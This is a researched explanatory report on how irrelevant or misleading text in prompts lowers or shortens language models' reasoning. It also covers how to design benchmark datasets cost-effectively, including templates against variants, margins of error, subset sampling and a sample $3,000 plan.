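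Shorter working doesn't always lower accuracy. The largest reduction in length in the study, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered GPQA Diamond questions after an unrelated earlier exchange, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. On the same benchmark, gpt-oss-120b shortened its working by 66% when the question followed text from Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell by 20.7 points. Some of what Gemini left out was probably unnecessary checking.

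The models still worked on the right problem. Rodionov and colleagues read the working of Qwen3 32B, another reasoning model, and found only passing remarks about the plays. One remark was about whether the maths problem came from *Coriolanus*, and the model concluded that it did not and continued solving it. On easier problems, the model reached its first candidate answer after 698 tokens with the play and 797 without it. The working after that point shrank much more, by 36%, because the model did less checking.

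To find out whether the added text was suppressing the checks, the researchers took nearly complete reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3 32B continue from there with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. Without any added text, the model finished within 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it did so 46% of the time and was about half as likely to write "wait", a word that often introduces a check. The reasoning it continued from was identical, so the difference must have come from the added text.

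The model also reported more confidence in the same partial solutions when the prompt included irrelevant text. It had written these solutions without added text. It gave the highest confidence rating to 62% of them when the prompt contained only the problem, and to 90% when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. This higher confidence may be why the model stopped checking sooner, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

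Rodionov and colleagues then made two models check their olympiad solutions by adding "Wait, let's check everything again." With the Shakespeare text still in the prompt, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they removed the text before the check, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% the model had scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5 27B gained less, reaching 69.3% with the text removed, well below its original 74.5%.

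Longer working alone did not restore accuracy either. The researchers trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples that contained irrelevant text, after which it wrote almost as much with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare as without. The added text still reduced its accuracy on a set of competition problems from 96.1% to 93.8%. Before the training, accuracy had dropped from 94.5% to 91.4%. Some of the harm must therefore come from errors in the working as well as from its shorter length.

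### Random text and misleading text

ZDNet Korea reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in *Lost in the Noise* fell from 77.8% to 48% when irrelevant text surrounded the question. A language model or the makers of a benchmark had designed that text to look relevant. Purely random text lowered accuracy less.

The study used 2,766 questions from 11 datasets, which covered finding answers in documents, reasoning, bias and other questions about a model's behaviour, and the use of tools. It tested each question alone, with random documents, with random chat histories and with misleading text. Here are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, including those on two of the datasets:

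| Added text | Reported average | Ordinary average | AIME 2025 | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 84.0% |
| Random documents | 70.8% | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Random chats | 62.5% | 67.3% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| Misleading text | 48.0% | 57.0% | 83.2% | 33.0% |

The reported average is a harmonic mean, which a few low scores can pull down sharply. With misleading text, an ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 23 points instead of 30. The choice of average matters even more for the study's most dramatic result, an 80.6% fall for the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its score on one of the tool-use datasets dropped from 10.2% to 0.8%, and that low score dominates the harmonic mean. The ordinary average still falls by 45%, from 48.5% to 26.8%.

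Misleading text was most harmful when the answer had to come from documents. Questions in MultiHop-RAG require facts from several documents, and the misleading documents resemble real evidence. A model that relies on one has misjudged evidence, which is a serious mistake, but one that a careful person might also make. On the maths problems from AIME 2025, misleading text did no more harm than random text.

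The study's written summary wrongly gives random text as the cause of Gemini's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on a test of social bias, and ZDNet Korea repeats the claim. The results table lists the 60.5% score under misleading text. Gemini scored 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random chats.

Random chats still caused some large falls. Gemini dropped from 74.8% to 40.0% on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. Those tasks are themselves conversations, which may make it harder for a model to detect where an unrelated chat ends and the task begins.

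The study also overstates the gain from its training method. It reports that training raised Qwen3 4B's average score with random documents from 35.7% to 55.5%. But the 11 scores in the post-training row have a harmonic mean of about 45%, so the improvement was roughly half as large as reported.

A single irrelevant sentence can also cause errors, depending on what it says. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) reports that wrong answers to maths problems became more than twice as likely when the problem included a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The researchers had selected sentences that caused errors, so the result doesn't show the effect of an average irrelevant remark. Doubling can also be a small change, since an error rate of 2% would rise to only 4%.

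### Why unrelated words might affect an answer

An irrelevant sentence such as "Computers are useful" can make a model less likely to name Berlin as the capital of Germany, even though the sentence gives it no wrong answer to copy. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this effect in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They examined the internal computations of five small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL, as the models completed sentences such as "The capital of Germany is".

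Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. In the main example, adding "Computers are useful" to the prompt lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. If a rival token's logit stayed the same, the odds of "Berlin" against that token would fall to about a third of what they were.

However, irrelevant text usually lowers the logits of rival answers too. Across the factual questions, a short unrelated statement lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average in Llama 3.1 8B but reduced its lead over the strongest rival by only 0.28. An irrelevant paragraph of about 100 tokens reduced the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5 7B, the short statements slightly increased the lead.

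The explanation centres on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where it is predicting the next one. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens it can read. Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect in four steps:

1. The model adds associated information to its representations of both "Germany" and "Computers". The information about Germany stays almost unchanged when the irrelevant sentence is present.
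2. Some heads copy content from the irrelevant words to the position where the model predicts the answer.
3. Other heads, which normally pick out possible answers, almost completely ignore the irrelevant words.
4. A small group, which the researchers call intrusion heads, shifts some of its attention from the question to the irrelevant words. These heads then add content related to computers and contribute less support for "Berlin".

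The intrusion heads supported "Berlin" less, mainly because the question's own words contributed less to that support. The word "Computers" contributed almost nothing directly against "Berlin".

To test whether these heads matter, Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten of them in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text at the position where the model predicts the next token. They had chosen the heads using simple factual questions, then tested the same change on four other tasks in four of the models. It restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average, and 48.5% and 63.3% on the two tasks with irrelevant documents. The models could still use helpful text fairly well, so the change didn't simply make them ignore everything before the question.

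Another intervention replaced the model's internal state at the last token, at each step, with the state from a run without the distractor. This restored 97.6% of the lost accuracy. The result shows where the damage accumulated, but a large recovery is unsurprising because the replacement state already contains the results of a computation done without the distractor.

The evidence that intrusion heads contribute to errors in these models is fairly good, but it may not extend to much larger models or to long reasoning. None of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters, and for each question the researchers chose the short distractors that reduced performance the most. Randomly chosen distractors produced the same pattern, but with a smaller drop in performance.

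The account would fit one feature of Zhang and colleagues' results, because made-up words could draw attention away from the question even though they give a model little meaningful content to copy. It doesn't directly explain why irrelevant text often improves answers. Perhaps weaker contributions from the question sometimes reduce support for a wrong answer that was narrowly ahead.

### Why the studies appear to disagree

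GPT-5.5 lost less than a point in one study, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 30 points in another. Most of this gap comes from the type of text, because made-up words contain no false evidence. Gemini's ordinary average, which includes tasks that depend on documents or tools, fell by six points with random documents.

The type of irrelevant text can also explain why it sometimes shortens a model's working and sometimes lengthens it. A model can rule out a passage of Shakespeare at once. In *Lost in the Noise*, models wrote more and scored lower as the added text became more similar to the question, presumably because they worked through whether to use it. The Bangla distractors in the previous section also made reasoning models write more.

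The findings on reasoning effort are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues found that it made models more stable, while Rodionov and colleagues found substantial losses in models that reason at length. Both teams tested gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Pro with high reasoning effort, the model used 2,041 reasoning tokens without added text and 1,631 with it, and its score fell by 0.4 points. On the olympiad problems, it used more than ten times as many tokens without added text, but adding text halved that number and lowered its score by 9.8 points. Reasoning seems to protect a model when a few hundred or a few thousand tokens are enough, but stopping early seems to do more harm on harder problems. Rodionov and colleagues also added over six times as much text, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the larger loss.

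Rodionov et al. and *Lost in the Noise* reported only averages. Zhang et al. also reported INS and WTD, but mostly with little or no reasoning. We therefore don't know how large WTD is for a strong reasoning model on problems that require tens of thousands of tokens.

### What this means for agents

Irrelevant text can raise a model's accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, leaving its benchmark average unchanged, but an agent using that model may still fail more often. Suppose a task has ten steps, an agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent will succeed about 60% of the time. Now suppose irrelevant text makes nine of the steps certain and reduces the other to 50%. Average accuracy per step is still 95%, but the agent will succeed only 50% of the time. If the weak step deletes a file or sends a payment, the mistake may be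 impossible to undo.

This calculation is only an illustration, because real agents can sometimes notice and correct errors. *Lost in the Noise* tested agents more directly, giving models tools such as a document search and a calculator and letting them plan in several steps. The tools improved results on clean questions, but with any of the three kinds of added text, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The paper suggests that agents trusted what their tools returned, carried early mistakes into later steps and then searched for more irrelevant material. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

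A developer could have a different model check important steps. The made-up words affected different questions in different models, so they would probably not cause a second model to fail at the same step, though it might share other mistakes with the first.

Giving a model a self-contained subtask in a fresh prompt may also help. Removing Shakespeare before the final check recovered most of Gemma's lost accuracy, while models asked for maximum effort still shortened their working about as much as before. In a real task, though, someone or something has to decide what to remove. *Lost in the Noise* tested three automatic methods for improving prompts or organising context and found little benefit, partly because the methods sometimes discarded information the task needed.

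## Representativeness against cost in designing the dataset

A dataset can represent the questions people ask or the conditions under which a model might fail. Estimating how often a model will be right for its users requires a dataset in which common kinds of question are common, while finding its weaknesses requires enough questions of every kind, including rare ones, to reveal poor performance on any of them. Both aims draw on the same budget, but a designer can often serve both by including extra rare questions and giving them less weight in the overall score.

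### Including enough rare questions

Suppose 2% of the questions people ask contain long numbers. A random sample of 1,000 questions will include about 20 of them. If a model answers 80% of those correctly, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, which is too wide to be much use. With 200 such questions, the margin would be about 6 points.

The designer could therefore use 200 questions with long numbers and 800 without. If the model scores 80% on the first group and 95% on the second, the plain average is 92%. This is too low because long numbers appear in 20% of the dataset but only 2% of real use. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 95, or 94.7%.

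This raises the margin of error on the overall score only slightly, from about 1.4 points to 1.5, because the sample still has 800 ordinary questions, down from 980.

The weights depend on who uses the model. If long numbers appear in 10% of an accountant's questions, the same results give a score of 93.5%. A designer should publish the score for each group of questions so that readers can apply their own weights.

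The designer would have to search about 10,000 real questions to find 200 with long numbers. A program can do that search by counting digits, but it can't easily detect irrelevant facts, so a person or a model would have to read every question to find natural distractors.

Generating variants of a question that differ only in number length is easier than collecting real examples, and it shows how longer numbers affect accuracy on that question. But real questions with long numbers may also have more steps or less familiar subjects, so accuracy on the variants may not match accuracy on the long-number questions people ask. Only results on real questions belong in a weighted estimate of real-world accuracy, unless the generated questions closely resemble the real ones.

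A narrow margin of error doesn't show that a dataset covers everything it should. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech. Its results could be precise but miss an important part of the problem.

### Why more variants can't replace more questions

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An experiment might compare how quickly people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Testing more people gives more precise reading times for those 40 words, but any difference between the nouns and the verbs might come from the particular words chosen. To draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, the researcher has to treat the words as a sample, just like the people.

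Długosz and colleagues apply this argument to *GSM-Symbolic*, where extra variants of the 100 base questions reveal little about the rest of GSM8K.

Here is how the uncertainty divides between templates and variants. If a dataset has *T* templates with *V* variants each, the variance of the average score is:

σ_T²/*T* + σ_V²/(*TV*)

σ_T² measures how much a model's true accuracy varies from template to template. σ_V² measures how much its correctness varies among variants of one template. Adding variants shrinks only the second term, while adding templates shrinks both. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the total.

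Ivanova and colleagues suggested in the ICLR Blogposts article that answers to variants of one template are correlated. We can roughly estimate the two variances, σ_V² and σ_T², from the published averages. All 50 sets in *GSM-Symbolic* used the same templates, so differences between sets reflect only σ_V². Gemma 2 9B Instruct's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which gives a σ_V² of 100 × 0.03², or 0.09. For right-or-wrong answers with an average accuracy of 79.1%, the total variance is 0.791 × 0.209, or about 0.165, which leaves about 0.075 for σ_T².

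With these values, the margins of error are:

| Templates | Variants of each | Total questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±8.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±5.7 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | ±5.4 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | ±5.4 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | ±1.1 points |

An analyst who treated the 5,000 *GSM-Symbolic* variants as independent would report a margin of error of 1.1 points instead of 5.4. Errors this large are not unusual. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), citing a 2024 paper by Miller, warns that naive standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more.

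Repeating the same questions can create the same false confidence. The margins of error on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, are based on repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. By those margins, four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models differ. When Messing recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and the software that runs the agents, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

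The wider margin is appropriate only for claims about questions outside the dataset. Messing cites a 2026 report from NIST, the American standards agency, that distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from generalized accuracy. Someone interested only in a model's accuracy on the 100 published templates can treat them as fixed and leave out σ_T².

### Choosing the number of variants

Templates usually cost far more than variants, because a person has to write and check each one. If a template costs *c_T* and a variant costs *c_V*, the whole dataset costs *T*(*c_T* + *Vc_V*). Minimising the variance for a given budget leads to this formula:

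best *V* = √(*c_T*σ_V² / *c_V*σ_T²)

The formula for the best number of variants per template does not include the budget, so a designer with more money should make more templates and keep the number of variants for each the same.

Suppose a template costs $30. A variant costs 10 cents, because ten models each write 1,000 tokens in reply at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. With the variances estimated for Gemma, the best number of variants is the square root of (30 × 0.09) / (0.10 × 0.075), or about 19. Here is what $3,200 would buy:

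| Variants per template | Templates | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | ±7.7 points |
| 5 | 104 | ±5.9 points |
| 19 | 100 | ±5.5 points |
| 50 | 91 | ±5.7 points |
| 300 | 53 | ±7.4 points |

The exact number of variants matters little, since anything from 5 to 50 gives nearly the same precision. The best number is lower when answers cost more. If having people also answer the questions raises the cost of a variant to $2.50, the formula gives about four.

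Asking a model the same question repeatedly is usually a poor use of money for estimating its average accuracy. Messing tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average, and differences in prompt wording for less than 3%. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used the same number of calls for new questions first and then new wordings.

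The shares of variance from each source can be very different on other benchmarks. On a safety benchmark where other models judged the answers, Messing found that the choice of judge was the largest source of variance. He recommends running a small pilot to find where the variance comes from. The pilot should also check that every version of the prompt works. One of his MMLU prompts had no instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran too long and the program cut them off. If he had counted those replies as wrong, the wording of the prompt would have appeared to cause 70% of the variance.

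### Comparing two versions of the same question

A test of sensitivity needs the difference between two scores, which a designer can measure more precisely than either score alone. If both versions come from the same templates, a hard template lowers both scores and its difficulty cancels out. The variance of the difference is then:

σ_D²/*T* + 2σ_V²/(*TV*)

Here *V* is the number of variants in each version, and σ_D² measures how much the effect of the change differs between templates. The formula assumes that σ_V² is the same in both versions.

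For example, a distractor might have no effect on half the templates and lower accuracy by 20 points on the other half. The average fall is then 10 points and σ_D² is 0.01. With 100 templates and 19 variants in each version, the margin of error on the fall is 2.7 points. If the designer used a different set of 100 templates for each version, the margin would be 7.8 points.

Pairing doesn't remove σ_D², because templates can differ in how they respond to the change. A distractor about the price of a book may affect a model's answer to a question about money but not to one about distance. Even with unlimited variants, the margin in this example can't fall below 2 points unless the designer adds templates.

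The regression that Długosz and colleagues used assumes that the change has the same effect on the log-odds for every template. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends considering a random slope, an extra term that lets the effect vary between templates. In the regression formula, (1|Id) would become (1 + Variant|Id). Długosz and colleagues' results don't depend entirely on the simpler assumption, because they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole templates. If the effect differs a lot between templates, the estimates vary more from one resample to the next and the intervals widen.

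### What real designs cost

For illustration, this section uses round prices of $2 per million tokens that a model reads and $10 per million that it writes. Actual prices vary widely between models.

The irrelevant-text experiment by Zhang and colleagues was expensive mainly because the models had to process so much text. Testing each question in a 500-question benchmark twice with each of ten contexts takes 10,000 prompts. Each prompt contains 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text, so one model processes 100 million tokens, which costs $200. The full experiment had 1,690 questions and eight models, which comes to about 2.7 billion tokens and $5,400. The models also produced 540,800 answers, including those without added text, and another model graded all of them.

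The actual bill could be lower. Some companies charge less when many prompts begin with the same text, and each context here begins 1,000 prompts on a 500-question benchmark. Where the probability of the correct option is available, there is also no need to collect repeated answers. Zhang and colleagues used these probabilities and cut the contexts to 1,000 tokens. At that length, running 500 questions with ten contexts takes about 5 million input tokens.

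Hard problems are expensive because models write long answers to them. Measuring WTD on 500 problems, with 20 answers in each condition, would take about 450 million written tokens and cost $4,500 if the model wrote as much as Qwen3.5 27B did in the Shakespeare experiment. Reading 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare 10,000 times would add almost $1,300. By comparison, GPT-5.4's brief answers to 500 MMLU-Pro questions would cost less than $30 to write.

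To save money, the GSM-NoOp replication used 10 of the 50 GSM-Symbolic variants for each template. This was sensible because, with the variances estimated for Gemma, it widens the margin of error on an average score only from 5.4 points to 5.7.

Its larger cost came from discarding distractors, since only 117 of its 1,000 questions passed the stricter audit. At that rate, a designer would have to generate about 8,500 questions to keep 1,000. If each one costs 5 cents to generate and audit, an accepted question costs about 43 cents. The losses may also be uneven, leaving some templates with no acceptable distractors. A designer can avoid this by writing several distractors for each template, and more if none pass.

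Testing people costs much more per answer than testing a model. If a word problem takes two minutes and participants earn $15 an hour, each answer costs 50 cents, about 50 times the price of 1,000 tokens of model output. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes nearly 700 answers per version, or about $700 for two versions before any fees. Recruiting many people and giving each a few questions would keep the answers largely independent. Five-digit problems would cost more because they take longer.

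### Testing only some combinations of features

Varying number size, distractors and surrounding text, with two settings for each, gives eight combinations. Testing all eight may be affordable when questions are short, but not when each prompt contains 10,000 extra tokens or a person has to answer it.

One standard solution is to test only four combinations, chosen so that each feature is present in two and absent in two. Here are invented results:

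| Long numbers | Distractor | Surrounding text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 75% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 65% |

Suppose that long numbers lower accuracy by 15 points, that a distractor does too, and that surrounding text is harmless by itself but lowers accuracy by another 10 points when there is a distractor. The rows with long numbers average 67.5% and the others average 77.5%, so long numbers seem to lower accuracy by only 10 points. Their effect looks smaller than it is because the extra loss affects only the last row, which lowers the average for questions without long numbers.

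The remaining four combinations have the opposite bias. Under the same assumptions, accuracy would be 75% with only long numbers, 75% with only a distractor, 90% with only surrounding text and 50% with all three. Long numbers would then seem to lower accuracy by 20 points. If half the templates use the first four combinations and half use the others, the two estimates average to the correct 15 points. Each template still needs only four versions, and the dataset contains all eight combinations.

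Messing's safety results also suggest that testing every combination can be wasteful. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each reduced the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as using one prompt and one judge, and reduced the error by only another 5%.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each question based on earlier answers. To measure the effect of digit count, a program could lengthen the numbers after a correct answer and shorten them after a mistake. It would soon concentrate on lengths where the model is right about half the time, instead of spending money on sums that the model always or never solves.

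This works well only if accuracy falls steadily with length. The program could produce wrong results for a model that fails at seven digits because of how its tokens split the numbers but does better at nine. Models would also receive different questions, which makes them harder to compare.

Adaptive testing could also reduce the number of tokens WTD needs. A tester might start with four answers per question with irrelevant text and four without, then collect 16 more of each for the 100 questions that seem most affected. For a benchmark of 500 questions with 10,000-token contexts, this takes 36 million tokens of context instead of 100 million. The tester should use some of the new answers to pick the worst 50 questions and the rest to measure the fall. The measured fall may still be somewhat low, because four answers will miss some fragile questions.

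### Small subsets of a benchmark

Several methods try to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small part of it. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) compares the main ones. They all start with the results of other models, called source models, on every question. One method, Anchor Points, groups questions that the same models tend to get right and picks one question from each group. It then weights each answer by the size of its group.

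tinyBenchmarks adds item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing. In a simple version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

1 / (1 + e^(−αθ + β))

θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the question, and α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After estimating θ from a few answers, the method can predict the rest. metabench uses similar statistics to select the most informative question for each range of ability.

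Bowyer and colleagues predict scores more accurately by choosing questions that are closely related to the overall score but not to one another, and fitting a regression. But when the source models were weaker than the models being tested, random sampling beat nearly all the methods. This is common, since people usually want to test new models that are stronger than the old ones.

Random sampling also did well in a larger comparison. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, with 10% of the questions kept, the average error was 3.17 points for random sampling, 3.26 for tinyBenchmarks and 2.67 for the paper's own method, BestRand. BestRand runs a few inexpensive models on a pool of questions, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole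 pool.

Random subsets occasionally produce large errors, and testing more models doesn't solve the problem. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually hard subset lowers all their scores together. Ling and colleagues give a formula for the typical size of this shared error:

*s* = *c*σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*M*)

*M* is the number of models, ρ is the average correlation between their results, and σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores on individual questions. *c* depends only on the sizes of the subset and the benchmark. For 100 questions from a benchmark of 1,000, with σ at 0.4 and ρ at 0.3, the shared error is typically 3.8 points with one model, 2.3 with ten and 2.1 with an unlimited number. This is Clark's argument applied to models instead of people.

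### Do small subsets preserve sensitivity?

Ling et al. and Bowyer et al. judged subsets by how well they reproduced average scores or rankings. Neither result shows whether a subset would reproduce the effect of long numbers or irrelevant text, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would.

A method that avoids similar questions could break up the matched pairs. Models that solve a base question will usually solve its variant, so the method may drop the variant as redundant. The designer should therefore select whole templates and keep all their versions.

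A question can also predict average accuracy well but sensitivity poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text affected different questions in different models, so researchers can't use source models' results to predict which questions it will affect in a new model. WTD is especially vulnerable because the worst 10% of a 25-question subset is only three questions.

The effect of digit count may be more predictable, since many models struggle with long multiplications. A designer could test this by adapting BestRand to choose templates on which a few models show the same average drop in performance as on the whole set. Until someone checks that this works, a random sample of templates is safer.

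These methods also save less on a new dataset. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) notes that new and private benchmarks have no existing results, so someone has to pay to run the source models first. The method in *BayesAME* (2026) can determine how many questions it needs, but it too requires full results from reference models. Such methods make most sense for a benchmark that people will use many times, for instance to track a model during training.

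### Estimating results across many prompts

Language models can respond differently to different wordings of an instruction, and testing every wording on every question is expensive. PromptEval, a method from 2024, tests a limited number of combinations of wording and question and uses a statistical model to estimate the results for the rest. In its simplest form, the statistical model assigns a difficulty to each wording and each question, and uses both to predict whether the language model will answer correctly.

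The same approach could estimate average accuracy for many distractors or contexts at lower cost. It would be much less suitable for INS and WTD, which depend on a particular context changing the answer to a particular question. If the statistical model assumes a context makes every question slightly harder, it will average out the individual changes those scores are meant to measure.

Testing many wordings may not always be worthwhile. In Messing's MMLU experiment, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. But he also cites a study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points, so a pilot should include several formats.

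A single answer can also be unrepresentative. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who collect one answer per prompt may mistake random variation for an effect of the wording. When measuring average accuracy, using many different questions can make up for collecting only one answer to each. Finding out whether a particular question is fragile requires asking it repeatedly.

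### A plan for $3,000

Suppose a designer has $3,000 and wants to measure how digit count and distractors affect five models on school word problems, with human results for comparison. The designer also wants a preliminary measurement of the effect of surrounding text.

The designer draws 60 base questions at random from a larger set, without first checking which ones the models can solve. Each question becomes a template with six versions, three with short numbers and three with long ones. In each group of three, one version has no added sentence, one has a neutral sentence and one has a distractor. Each version has 20 variants, for a total of 7,200 questions.

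| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking templates | 60 × $30 | $1,800 |
| Model answers | 7,200 questions × 5 models × 1 cent | $360 |
| Test of surrounding text | 60 million tokens read and 12,000 answers | $240 |
| Human answers | 1,200 × 50 cents | $600 |
| Total | | $3,000 |

The designer should finish ten templates first and use them as a pilot. If a model gets every five-digit question right, the numbers need to be longer. The designer can also use the pilot to estimate σ_V² and σ_D² and decide whether to spend the remaining money on templates or variants. Ten templates are too few to estimate either precisely, so only a large discrepancy should change the plan.

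People answer only the four of the six versions that have an added sentence. Five people answer each version of each template. A hundred participants could do this with 12 questions each, and nobody should see the same template twice. Two other people should check the distractors beforehand. Removing questions afterwards because participants got them wrong would inflate the human scores.

To test the effect of surrounding text, the designer takes one short-number question without an added sentence from each template. Each model answers each question 20 times alone and twice with each of ten 10,000-token contexts. This is enough for a rough estimate of INS, after subtracting the noise floor, but not of WTD, because the worst tenth would contain only six questions.

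With the variances used earlier, the margin of error on how much accuracy a model loses with distractors rather than neutral sentences would be about 3 points. For people, it would be at least 3.4 points, and more after allowing for differences between participants and templates. The margin on a model's average accuracy for any one version would be about 7 points, so these 60 templates would give a poor estimate of how often the model is right in ordinary use. To estimate that, the designer could run each model once on 1,000 real questions with known answers, which would cost $50 for all five models at 1 cent an answer.
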